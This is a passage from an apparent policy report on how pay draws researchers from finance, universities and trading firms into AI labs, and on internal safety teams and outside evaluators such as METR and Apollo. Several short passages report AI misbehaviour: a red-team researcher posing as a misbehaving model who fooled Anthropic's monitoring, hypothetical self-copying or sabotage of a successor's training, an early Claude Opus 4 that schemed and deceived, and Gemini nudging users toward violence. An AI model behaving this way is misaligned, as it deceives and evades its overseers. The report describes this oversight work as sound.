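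Engineers in finance earned 25% more than engineers elsewhere. Those who graduated from a school one selectivity group higher earned 6.5% more in finance but only 2% more in other industries. Over the nine steps from the least to the most selective group, that compounds to about 76% in finance and 20% elsewhere. Once Célérier and Vallée accounted for the higher return to talent in finance, the premium for working there fell to 2.4%, too small to distinguish from zero.

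A famous school's teaching or alumni network can raise a graduate's pay regardless of talent. The researchers therefore compared engineers from the same school by their age at graduation, because weaker students often repeat a year before the entrance exam. The return to talent was still about three times higher in finance. It was higher still for engineers working abroad, where French alumni networks are presumably weaker.

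Célérier and Vallée's published version (2019) connects this result to the scale model. More talented people in finance directed larger projects, and larger projects brought higher pay. Both links were stronger in finance than in other industries.

### Why the studies disagree

The French study measures how much employers pay for talent, while the main Swedish result concerns who works in finance. Both could be right, because banks could pay their best engineers far more than other employers would without raising the average ability of everyone in finance.

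But this does not fully reconcile the two findings. Böhm and colleagues also found no sign that the reward for talent had grown faster in finance than elsewhere over the long run, while in France the reward for talent in finance had nearly tripled since the 1980s.

Much of the remaining difference probably comes from whom the two studies cover. The Swedish data include branch staff and insurance clerks, while the French data include only graduate engineers, many of them in jobs that relied heavily on skill with numbers. Célérier and Vallée found the highest returns in front-office jobs such as trading. A study of a whole industry could easily miss intense competition for a small group of its workers.

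The tests also differ in what they can detect. The top Swedish score groups together 4% of the population, whereas the French ranking divides an already select group into ten parts. The French ranking also measures exam preparation and ambition, and employers might reward those or the school's name rather than ability at work.

The rise in education that Philippon and Reshef found does not prove that finance attracted more capable people. As more Swedes went to university, the average cognitive score of graduates fell by about a third of a standard deviation, so an industry could hire many more graduates without hiring more capable people. *Finance and the Reallocation of Scientific, Engineering and Mathematical Talent* (Marin and Vona, 2022) found that people with science and engineering degrees moved towards finance, where they earned large premiums. This shows that finance changed the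 kinds of skill it hired, but a physics degree is only a rough measure of ability.

The Swedish study is the strongest evidence on the ability of an industry's whole workforce, because it measured ability before people started their careers and did not use pay as a measure of it. The French study is more informative about a small group of highly trained people. Together they suggest that high pay does not reliably raise an industry's average ability, but employers may still compete hard for the most capable people.

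### How far the finance evidence applies to AI

In some ways, jobs at frontier labs resemble those in the French study more than those at a Swedish bank. The labs recruit many people with advanced technical training, and a small improvement can affect an enormous amount of computing. A researcher can also take much of her knowledge to a competitor. Célérier and Vallée argue that finance pays so much for talent partly because of scale and portable skills, and both factors seem at least as strong in AI.

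People also seem to respond to pay when choosing between finance and technology. *Careers in Finance* reports that asset management and investment banking offered higher career earnings than banking, insurance and other sectors, even after adjusting for risk. That advantage shrank for later generations of workers, particularly relative to high tech. People starting work treated finance and high tech as substitutes, and their choices followed the difference in earnings.

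That supports the claim that higher pay attracts people to AI labs, but not necessarily that it attracts more capable people. Pay at the labs has also risen far faster than it did in Swedish finance, where the change took decades. Many people there entered finance young, and family and local connections seem to have helped them get in. These barriers may have kept capable outsiders from moving into finance as pay rose. A programmer or mathematician can probably move into AI more easily.

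Finance employed a fairly stable share of the Swedish workforce, so banks could have used higher pay to hire more selectively. But at a lab that grows as quickly as Anthropic has, the average ability of staff may fall even if the lab attracts many of the most capable people in the field.

The salaries an overseer pays are therefore a poor guide to how able its staff are. Swedish IT companies kept more able workers than finance did while paying less, presumably because many people preferred the work or had skills that suited it. But the pay difference was about 16%, and an overseer competing with a frontier lab faces a gap many times larger. If the French pattern holds in AI, the gap will be widest for exceptional researchers, including some of the people best able to find faults in a frontier model.

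## How researchers move from universities and trading firms into AI companies

The share of new AI PhDs from North American universities who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020, according to *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023). The move out of universities therefore started before OpenAI and Anthropic existed, and long before Meta made a $300 million offer. The move has involved young researchers far more than senior professors. Trading firms also lose people to the labs, but they pay well enough to compete for them.

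### New doctorates

Industry's share of graduates has fallen since its peak. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts it at 77% in 2022 and 65% in 2024. A chart in the same report gives 62.75% for 2024 because its total also includes graduates who were self-employed, out of work or in some other position.

Companies hired slightly more of these graduates in 2024 (288) than in 2022 (280), while university hiring rose from 79 to 145. Government hired nine in 2024, up from two in 2021. That count covers public bodies of every kind, so the number who joined an AI overseer straight from a doctorate must have been tiny.

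The shift seems to be weaker evidence against an academic brain drain than Stanford HAI suggests, because many new PhDs who stay in universities hold temporary research posts and may join a company a year or two later. The figures also stop before the very large pay offers of 2025.

The Computing Research Association (CRA), which runs the survey behind these numbers, has newer results for computer science as a whole. In the departments it follows over time, doctorates rose by 16% in 2025 to a record 1,351, and industry was still the most common destination for new computing PhDs. But new doctoral enrolments fell by 15%, so the number of graduates may start to fall around 2030.

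Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, followed about 150,000 computer scientists through their online profiles. Of those who finished a PhD in 2005, 26% were on the tenure track three years later and about 5% worked for Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft or IBM. For the class of 2020, the figures were 15% and 11%. The change was slightly larger among graduates of the top 50 departments. The six firms don't include OpenAI or Anthropic, so the study is better evidence about Google than about the newer labs.

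### How companies choose whom to hire

Companies might seek out good researchers, or they might attract people who always wanted to work in industry. Miserocchi and colleagues tested this with data from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference that publishes referees' scores for both accepted and rejected papers. A paper with middling scores could be accepted or rejected. The researchers compared accepted and rejected authors who first submitted between 2017 and 2020, weighting the rejected authors so that, as a group, they matched the accepted ones in referee scores, age, education and past jobs.

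Having a paper accepted raised an author's chance of moving to one of the six firms by 3 percentage points after one year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the following two years. The effect was largest for students and postdoctoral researchers. Among students, acceptance made men more likely to join the big firms and women more likely to take tenure-track jobs.

Companies respond to publications, but a publication is a noisy signal of ability. Miserocchi and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment at NeurIPS, another leading conference, in which a second set of reviewers rejected 60% of the papers that the first set had accepted. Some of the people companies overlook must be about as good as those they hire. An overseer with little money might find good candidates by reading the narrowly rejected papers.

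Publication records also suggest that companies hire the more influential academics. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) traced researchers' careers through the employers listed on their papers. About 8% of the 60,700 researchers in the sample had switched from a university to industry, and they averaged roughly three times as many citations as those who stayed. A quarter of AI researchers' moves out of the five highest-ranked institutions were into industry, a larger share than at lower-ranked institutions.

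Researchers who worked on deep learning, the method behind current AI models, were about 76% more likely to leave in a given year than others of the same seniority, gender and field. That figure fell to about 19% once Jurowetzki and colleagues also accounted for citations, output and collaborators. Much of the difference therefore came from demand for well-known researchers, many of whom worked on deep learning.

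As a measure of ability, citations have the same faults as any count of publications, but they do not depend on pay. They also show the same pattern in a later study by some of the same team, *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), which found that young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions were the most likely to leave. This is stronger evidence that AI companies attract unusually capable people than anything in the Swedish data on finance.

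### Professors who leave, and professors with two jobs

Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, searched LinkedIn for AI professors at North American universities who joined or founded a company between 2004 and 2018. They found 211, of whom 62 had founded start-ups. One left in 2004, compared with 40 in 2017 and 40 in 2018. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind hired 22 of them, Amazon 16 and Microsoft 12. The true number is probably higher, because when the researchers checked four universities, their LinkedIn sample covered about 71% of the AI professors there.

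Although few professors left over the 15 years, one departure could remove a whole speciality, because a university in the study had only seven AI professors on average. The professors who left also became more prominent over time. In universities that lost at least one, those who left accounted for about 5% of AI professors' citations between 2005 and 2011, and almost 19% in 2018.

The more recent figures in CRA's *Faculty Growth & Attrition*, which cover computing as a whole, are less alarming. Only 7.5% of the professors whom departments lost in 2025 went to industry, while 39% retired and 38% moved to other universities. Departments had more trouble recruiting. Of the 98 with an unfilled post, 46% blamed candidates who turned them down, and 21% blamed a lack of qualified ones. Some of the candidates who declined may have preferred a company, but others presumably chose another university.

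Government job records are more complete than surveys or LinkedIn because they do not depend on anyone updating a profile. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) matched published papers to US Census Bureau employment data for 42,000 AI researchers. The share working outside universities rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. The share of academics leaving each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% over the 2010s and into the early 2020s. Among those under 40, it rose from about 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021. About 70% of those who left were still in industry five years later.

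The study is limited as evidence about frontier labs because its data end in 2021, before ChatGPT's release, and its definition of "industry" is broad. It includes any employer other than a college or similar institution, so a researcher who joined a hospital or an independent evaluator would count as having gone into industry.

Researchers who left for industry earned about 63% more than similar researchers who moved from one university to another. The gap reached $1.5 million a year only among the best-paid 1%. The typical raise in these years was good but not enormous, which suggests that other attractions mattered too.

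Some professors take an industry job without resigning. Gofman and Jin counted 211 professors who moved into industry, 70 of whom kept their university posts. In the Census data, the share of academic AI researchers with a second job rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021, while the share among scientists in general stayed flat. The real figures are higher because the records leave out most consulting.

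Some professors take leave from their universities to work at AI companies. Jewish World Review's *AI poaching* cites Alexander Imas, who recently joined Google, and Chad Jones and Anton Korinek, who joined Anthropic. All three had published research on the economic effects of advanced AI. Professors on leave keep their university posts and may return with useful experience. In the meantime, a government that wants independent advice has to check whether a professor also works for an AI company.

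### What universities lose

Students lose teaching when AI professors leave. Gofman and Jin compared universities that lost many AI professors with those that lost few, and counted how many of their graduates founded AI start-ups. When departures of tenured professors rose by one standard deviation, the number of founders among students who graduated four to six years later was nearly 5% lower, and those founders raised 20% less early funding.

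Departures one to three years before graduation had no clear effect, presumably because those students had already learned from the professor, while students who arrived later could not. Departures did not reduce start-ups in other areas of information technology, so a general decline in the university is unlikely to explain the result. Winners of prestigious AI fellowships also continued to enroll. The number of start-ups is a narrow measure of education, but the result is consistent with professors passing advanced knowledge of AI to students in person. Overseers also need to hire people with that knowledge.

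These moves also reduce the amount of research the public can read. Akcigit and colleagues found that, three years after leaving universities, researchers published about 64% fewer papers than those who had moved between universities. The researchers who left also filed more than six times as many patents. Miserocchi and colleagues compared people joining the six big firms with people starting tenure-track jobs and found that those at the firms published 57% fewer papers after five years. They estimate that, as a result, about 1,050 AI papers and nearly 2,000 papers in other areas of computer science are missing from the public record each year.

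That estimate is rough, as the paper acknowledges. It overstates the loss if researchers publish in a burst to get hired by a company, since some of the later drop would have happened anyway, and understates it if they would otherwise have kept improving.

Counting papers may also exaggerate the damage. The researchers who joined big firms produced more of the most highly cited AI papers, though fewer in other fields. Jurowetzki and colleagues found that a researcher's citations rose after the move, then fell back over roughly ten years. In their 2025 study, however, they found that researchers' work became less novel and less influential after they left.

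The most serious loss for oversight may be researchers with no stake in the results. Akcigit and colleagues point out that universities help hold AI developers to account through peer review, replication (repeating a study to see whether the result holds) and independent evaluation. A company earns nothing by replicating a rival's claim and can embarrass itself by replicating its own. Replication also takes skilled people a long time.

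Some questions go unstudied because no company would profit from the answer. Nur Ahmed, one of the researchers behind the 21% figure, told MIT Sloan that postdoctoral researchers tend to follow the benchmarks industry sets instead of thinking about problems differently. The MIT Sloan article lists public health and bias in AI models as subjects that a profit-driven agenda could neglect.

A company can also discourage work it dislikes. Jurowetzki and colleagues cite Timnit Gebru, who led a team on AI ethics at Google and lost her job in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said she had resigned. A tenured professor would not have needed permission to publish the paper.

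### Whether universities should compete on pay

In *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad*, an essay first published in *Nature*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) urge universities not to try to match the companies' offers. They argue that huge salaries rest on a myth of the lone genius. Large collaborations write papers with more impact than small ones, and the teams around Nobel laureates have grown steadily. They conclude that money does more good spent on building a strong institution than on hiring a star.

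They want universities to pay graduate students and postdoctoral researchers more and to limit the pay of famous professors. They also want universities to reward people who advise governments or maintain free software, and to defend researchers from political and corporate pressure. They cite Apertus, a language model from Swiss public institutions whose code, weights and training data are all open, as an example to follow. They note that research jobs that allow publication can attract people at salaries roughly 20% lower than jobs that forbid it.

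The evidence on teams does not quite support the essay's conclusion. A large team may succeed because of a few exceptional members, and one of the essay's examples of a strong institution is Google DeepMind, which pays very well. Holding down the pay of famous professors would also make them easier to poach. The advice about junior staff is sounder, since young researchers are the most likely to leave and a modest raise means more to them. But even if researchers accepted 20% less pay for the freedom to publish, that would cover only a small part of the pay gap with a frontier lab.

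The companies' defenders also reply that researchers go where the computers are. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent $380 billion on AI in 2025, by Sanders and Schneier's count, and no university can buy anything comparable. A researcher who studies how very large models behave may learn more in a year at a company lab than in five at a university, and some of what she learns will reach the public.

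Companies also give back to universities. The Michael Dukakis Institute quotes an earlier statement from Google that it had given more than $250 million to academic research since 2005, hosted over 30 visiting professors a year and seen many professors return to their universities. This help is small compared with current spending on AI, and a professor who relies on a company's computers has a reason to avoid upsetting that company. Public computing power would remove that dependence. Apertus shows that public institutions can train a useful model, although it is not meant to match the most advanced ones.

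Some researchers who join AI companies may be leaving academia because of cuts as much as for money. The Association of American Universities describes a survey in which the share of young US scientists who expected to stay in academia fell from 66% to 44% over six months, as the new administration disrupted federal science. The survey covered all sciences, and respondents had to recall what they had expected beforehand, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

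### Recruiting from trading firms

For many years, trading firms were the obvious place for a mathematician or physicist to get rich. AI companies now make comparable offers to people straight out of university. In *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs*, Sternlicht (2025) reported high six-figure and even seven-figure pay for new PhDs in AI-related fields.

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI also recruited quantitative researchers, or quants, who already worked at trading firms. Quants build statistical models to predict prices, and they are used to finding faint patterns in noisy data and testing whether those patterns are real. Their engineering colleagues make software run as fast as the hardware allows. Both skills are useful for training large models. A few people moved much earlier. Mark Chen, who became OpenAI's chief research officer in 2025, worked as a quantitative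 trader before he joined the company in 2018.

There is no reliable public count of how many quants have followed.

Trading firms have responded with higher pay, including first-year packages for new graduates that insiders say reach up to $1 million. They have also bought far more computing power than most universities could. XTX Markets, a London firm, has more than 25,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models, and is spending over €1 billion on data centres in Finland. Jane Street advertises a cluster of thousands of these chips to machine-learning recruits. Researchers can therefore run large experiments at a trading firm, but the results will almost certainly stay secret.

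The Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer assembled about 10,000 Nvidia processors for its trading research, and in 2023 it founded DeepSeek, an AI company that competes with the labs.

### Non-compete agreements

A non-compete agreement bars someone who leaves a company from working for its rivals for a set period. In quantitative trading, the period often lasts six months to two years. The firm usually keeps paying a base salary during that time, but not the bonus that makes up most of a successful researcher's income. Firms may also use garden leave, a long notice period during which the person remains an employee and normally cannot start any other job.

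Garden leave delays a move to any employer, but a non-compete normally covers only competitors, and an AI lab does not usually compete with a trading firm. A quant with only a non-compete might have to wait a year to join another trading firm but be free to start at Anthropic the next month. Much depends on the wording of the contract, and the labs' growing interest in financial products could make it harder to tell whether they count as competitors.

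There is some evidence that non-competes push people out of their field. Matt Marx's *The Firm Strikes Back* (2011), which drew on interviews with speech-recognition specialists and a survey of engineers in many industries, found that some people with non-competes had left their technical field to avoid a lawsuit. Non-competes also make people less likely to change jobs. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) found that after Michigan began to enforce the agreements in 1985, the rate at which its inventors changed jobs fell by about 8% relative to inventors in comparable states.

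Non-compete law varies widely from place to place. California refuses to enforce most non-competes, so a researcher in San Francisco can leave OpenAI and start at Anthropic within days. Florida, where the trading firm Citadel Securities has its headquarters, passed a law in 2025 that allows non-competes of up to four years for highly paid staff. The US Federal Trade Commission gave up trying to ban them nationally the same year.

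British courts enforce a non-compete if they consider it reasonable. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had used non-competes of up to a year for some of its staff in Britain, on full pay. These agreements slow its rivals, but they need not stop a researcher from joining UK AISI, which sells nothing and so is not a competitor, as long as the researcher keeps DeepMind's information confidential.

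### Moves between labs

The best-known figures on moves between labs come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks workers through their online profiles. It reported in 2025 that OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI. Between Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. Anthropic still employed 80% of its recruits two years after hiring them, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

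These figures probably have the direction right, but the ratios are less reliable than they look, partly because they depend on the size of each company. If one lab has three times as many engineers as another and the same proportion of each group switches sides, three engineers will leave the larger lab for every one who leaves the smaller. A fast-growing company also has more vacancies to fill and fewer long-serving staff who might be restless. With only a few dozen moves in a year, one team leaving together can change the result.

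People update their online profiles late or not at all, and some researchers at the labs deliberately keep theirs vague. OpenAI and Anthropic give much of their staff the title "member of technical staff", which makes it hard to tell a leading researcher from a new engineer. Even careful academic studies lose most of their subjects. Miserocchi and colleagues began with almost 900,000 computer science authors, matched about 277,000 to a profile and could use only about 150,000. People who keep full public profiles may well be the most interested in changing jobs.

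SignalFire's figures also predate Anthropic's stock market listing. Anthropic's staff now hold shares that they can sell only gradually, which gives them a reason to stay for now but may make it easier to leave later.

### Whether finance takes people from AI oversight

Finance seems to compete for researchers mainly with the AI labs. In the Census data, young academics who left went mostly to professional and technical services or to information, two sectors that include the big technology companies, and relatively few went to finance. In Gofman and Jin's study, Morgan Stanley, American Express and JP Morgan hired AI professors, but Google, Amazon and Microsoft hired more. *Careers in Finance* found that people starting work also treat finance and technology as substitutes. A quant who turned down Jane Street would probably have gone to Google or a lab, and only rarely to a government institute.

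However, these studies could miss people who join trading firms before publishing any AI research. Akcigit and colleagues identify AI researchers by their published papers, so a gifted mathematics student who joins a trading firm at 22, an age at which these firms recruit heavily, never enters their data. Some of these students might otherwise have earned a doctorate in AI and then worked for an overseer, but probably few, since nine new AI PhDs went into government in 2024.

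Finance has a larger indirect effect because it gives researchers at the labs another well-paid option, which helps keep the labs' pay high. But an overseer could also hire from finance. Some quants in their thirties have already earned enough to accept a government salary, and a non-compete that keeps them out of other trading firms would rarely stop them from testing AI models.

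## Safety researchers inside AI companies and evaluators outside them

According to the most recent public count, about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025. They look for ways to keep AI systems under human control and prevent serious harm. Some work at frontier labs and others at organisations that try to check the labs. The outside organisations gained much better access to the labs' models in 2026, but the labs still decide who gets access and how much the public can read.

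### How many people work on technical safety

The count comes from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which lists organisations and estimates how many full-time staff each has. It also found about 500 people in non-technical safety work, such as policy research. An earlier version, for 2022, found 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff. Some of that growth may reflect better counting. The technical estimate for 2016 rose from under 50 in the earlier version to over 100 in the later one, presumably because the earlier version missed people already in the field.

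*Safety Research & Resources*, an online reference, notes that the technical figure covers 68 organisations that explicitly label their work "AI safety". It contrasts this with a broader estimate of "several thousand people" from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, which includes researchers at major labs and universities. An engineer at Google who spends one day a week testing whether a model follows instructions would count as one person in a broad estimate, as a fifth of a person in a count of full-time equivalents, and not at all in a count of dedicated safety teams.

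Counting everyone at an organisation can also inflate the total. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* listed 25 people at Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but an employee of the centre wrote in a comment on the analysis that perhaps a quarter of them worked on the governance of very powerful AI.

The share of safety researchers who work at frontier labs is harder to estimate, because labs rarely publish the size of their safety teams. Suppose 500 people do technical safety work outside the labs. Anthropic has 5,300 staff and OpenAI has 4,000. If 2% of them work on safety, the two labs employ 27% of the field, and if 10% do, they employ 65%. Including Google DeepMind would raise the share. It could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to two-thirds, depending mostly on whether the count includes people who build filters against misuse or run routine tests.

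Training programmes bring in many of the newcomers. The best known is MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors for a few months. In 2024, it surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 78% of the 72 who replied were doing alignment research, either in a job or independently. Only one was working on making AI more capable. But fewer than half of the alumni responded, and those who had left the field probably had less reason to reply. The survey also counts a safety job at a lab as a success, so it can't show how many alumni became overseers.

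By one estimate, between 2,000 and 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, several times the number of full-time technical posts counted a year earlier. Many of these fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, so the field doesn't seem short of talented beginners. Evaluators have more trouble finding people who understand labs' training methods well enough to challenge a lab's own experts.

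### Why safety researchers join labs

Labs use their newest models internally before releasing them, and their own researchers can study the models during that time. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise then. For example, a model might start running copies of itself without permission or tamper with the training of its successor. An outsider who tests only the finished model, shortly before launch, is too late to catch this and can't see whether the company's monitoring covers every use of the model or how managers respond to alerts.

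METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how one of its researchers worked inside Anthropic for three weeks, playing the part of a misbehaving AI model. The researcher managed to disable or fool Anthropic's monitoring software with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had been able to read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's written reasoning. Nobody could have discovered either fact by querying a public model.

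Labs also have the computing power for large experiments, and their staff may be able to influence the people who run the company. By late July 2026, 1,134 people had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement by employees of frontier AI companies. A copy of the signatory list shows 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI (akrolsmir, 2026). In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging the industry to slow down and let outside evaluators in. The staff may have persuaded him, or he may already have agreed with them.

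But their influence is limited. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the company's share prospectus that Anthropic would bring in the evaluators on its own but take the other steps only if the whole industry did. Nearly a quarter of the signatories were anonymous, which suggests some staff thought it risky to sign openly.

Outsiders can sometimes find dangerous behaviour in a product, and get the company to change it, without any special access. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused when asked directly to endorse it. According to Founders Pledge, a charity that recommended funding for FAR.AI's work, Google then built its own tests for manipulation and cut the model's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Founders Pledge has an interest in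 presenting work it recommended as a success.

### Why some stay out

A safety researcher at a lab usually owns shares in it. If she persuades managers to delay a profitable model, she may lower the value of her own savings. If the lab's share price halved, the engineer with four offers would lose £1.2 million before tax. Some lab employees say their shares barely affect their judgement and that they can do a lot of good by giving the money away. Critics have suggested that anyone who assesses risk for a lab should sell their shares in it. Paying safety staff less would also reduce the conflict of interest, but it would give strong researchers a reason to work on making models more capable instead.

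Companies can also use shares to keep people quiet. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the policy and said it had never taken anyone's vested shares. Even without such an agreement, researchers normally need a lab's permission to publish what they learn there.

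The company can also close a safety team. OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team, saying it was integrating the work more deeply into its other research. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune later reported that the team never received the promised 20%. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks and so stayed in the field, but his departure left OpenAI without the person best placed to demand the promised computing power.

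The closure of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team in early 2026 was a smaller loss. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had transferred the team's seven members and given its leader, Joshua Achiam, the title of "chief futurist". *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed the transfers and described the change as a routine reorganisation. According to dev.ua's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with delivering the company's mission to the world*, the team's job was to help employees and the public understand the company's mission and the effects of AI, although its name suggests technical research and OpenAI had once described its work as making AI systems safe and trustworthy.

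OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, in August 2026 and gave its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The OECD entry is an AI-generated summary of a news report, so some details may be inaccurate.

A reasonable defence of these changes is that safety researchers who sit with product teams may influence more decisions than a separate group that nobody has to consult. But a separate team has a leader who can ask for computing power, object to a release and resign in public. Reorganisation also makes it much harder for outsiders to tell whether the same people are still doing the same work.

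### How independent evaluators work

In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR described its first tests of frontier models, GPT-4 and Claude, as informal pilots and asked people not to call them audits. By early 2026, it was examining the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

METR listed 27 technical staff on its website in November 2026, along with smaller policy and operations teams. It is a non-profit funded mainly by donations, and it earns a little from a contract to advise the EU AI Office. It has never accepted money from AI companies, but they give it a lot of free access to their models. If a lab withdrew that access, METR's research would become slower and more expensive.

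METR has far more money than it had a year ago. In its *Progress Report* (2025), METR said each of its three main research programmes could use about $5 million in 2026. METR's *Updates* then reported around $71 million in new commitments over the six months to August 2026. That $71 million would cover about four days of Anthropic's personnel costs at the third-quarter rate.

Apollo Research, based in London, had roughly 20 staff in 2025. It specialises in studying scheming, in which an AI model secretly works against its developers. Apollo started with philanthropic grants and now also offers a monitoring product called Watcher. If it sold Watcher to a lab that it also assessed, it would have a financial reason to stay on good terms with that lab. METR's funding rules are meant to avoid this kind of conflict of interest.

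Apollo has tested models before their release. In 2025, it advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4 because the model schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic published this advice in its own report on the model and said it had largely fixed the problem before launch. When evaluators' findings appear mainly in a lab's report, they depend on the lab to report them candidly.

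Accenture is a consulting firm with hundreds of thousands of employees. Faculty, the specialist AI business that leads its evaluation work, had more than 400 when Accenture agreed to buy it in January 2026, but few of them are likely to be experts in testing frontier models. Unlike METR, Accenture takes money from the lab it evaluates. Anthropic plans to give its evaluators about as much access as an employee has, but how much they may publish is not yet settled.

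Testing unreleased models also makes an evaluator a target for hackers. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole a key to its account for public models and spent a substantial amount of its credit. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes how METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and keeps the most sensitive material from most of its staff. A small evaluator therefore has to pay for security specialists as well as researchers.

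### Whether evaluators lose staff to labs

There is good evidence that labs make it harder for evaluators to recruit, but little evidence of how many people evaluators lose to them. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, wrote in *Quick takes* that hiring excellent researchers and engineers was the main constraint on METR's work. She said METR has to compete directly with labs because safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how a model was trained. METR's fundraising limited its hiring, especially as lab pay rose sharply. Barnes was asking for donations at the time, so she had a reason to stress the problem, but her explanation fits the size of the pay gap.

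People also move from AI companies to outside evaluators. Tom Cunningham, a senior economist, joined METR in 2025 from OpenAI, where he had been a data scientist. METR also reported in mid-2026 that it had hired researchers from top PhD programmes. But an organisation has more reason to publicise hires like these than to announce that someone has left for Anthropic.

Someone at METR once argued that the labs' unwillingness to share access was a bigger obstacle than METR's capacity or expertise. Staff may matter more now that one lab has given METR access.

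### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a company without being its employee. Some banking regulators already station examiners at the banks they supervise. In his September essay, quoted at length in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving such a team "ongoing, employee-like access". Besides testing finished models, the evaluators would help assess how the company trains them, check whether it followed its safety commitments, and report incidents.

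Anthropic chooses the evaluators and announced the first, Accenture, on 18 September. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promises that embedded evaluators will be able to watch models during training, follow the decisions behind them and talk to staff. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

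A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out requirements for evaluators, including independence, which rules out owning shares in the company or depending on it financially or operationally. Accenture's position is awkward by that standard. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work and that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic said that pooled or government money would be better but that neither was available yet.

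Accenture has annual revenue of about $70 billion, so it could afford to lose this contract. Even if it received all of Anthropic's $1 billion, that would be only about 0.3% of its revenue over five years. But the managers who run the evaluations depend on the contract far more than the firm does, and Accenture's wider business with Anthropic gives it another reason to avoid a quarrel.

METR's team arrived at Anthropic in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment, desks and access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessors. That is about one METR evaluator for every 880 Anthropic employees. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them, but it can remove sensitive information in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides what information falls into those categories.

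The weakness of that arrangement became clear within three weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR had kept the right to disclose the removal and to describe how much its conclusions relied on the missing material. For the *Frontier Risk Report* earlier in the year, METR had been able to state that the companies had removed nothing important, apart from a few exceptions noted in the text.

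Even so, access let METR correct a misleading impression. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a report Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", and an outsider who read only that version would have had no reason to object. In the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

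Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it lacks independence, staff and authority. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab employees. An accountant with ties that close to a client might have to step aside. However, METR has published findings that embarrass Anthropic, including the scale of the redactions and flaws in the company's monitoring. The objection about authority is harder to answer, since Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily and could withdraw it.

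Other companies have begun to give outsiders similar access. An employee from METR and another from Redwood Research, also a non-profit, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses, which METR reported in October. Apollo Research is preparing to become an embedded evaluator too. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to prove or disprove in public reports. It warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators get too few resources or if companies ignore their findings. Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them.

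### Whether lab employees' donations could pay for evaluators

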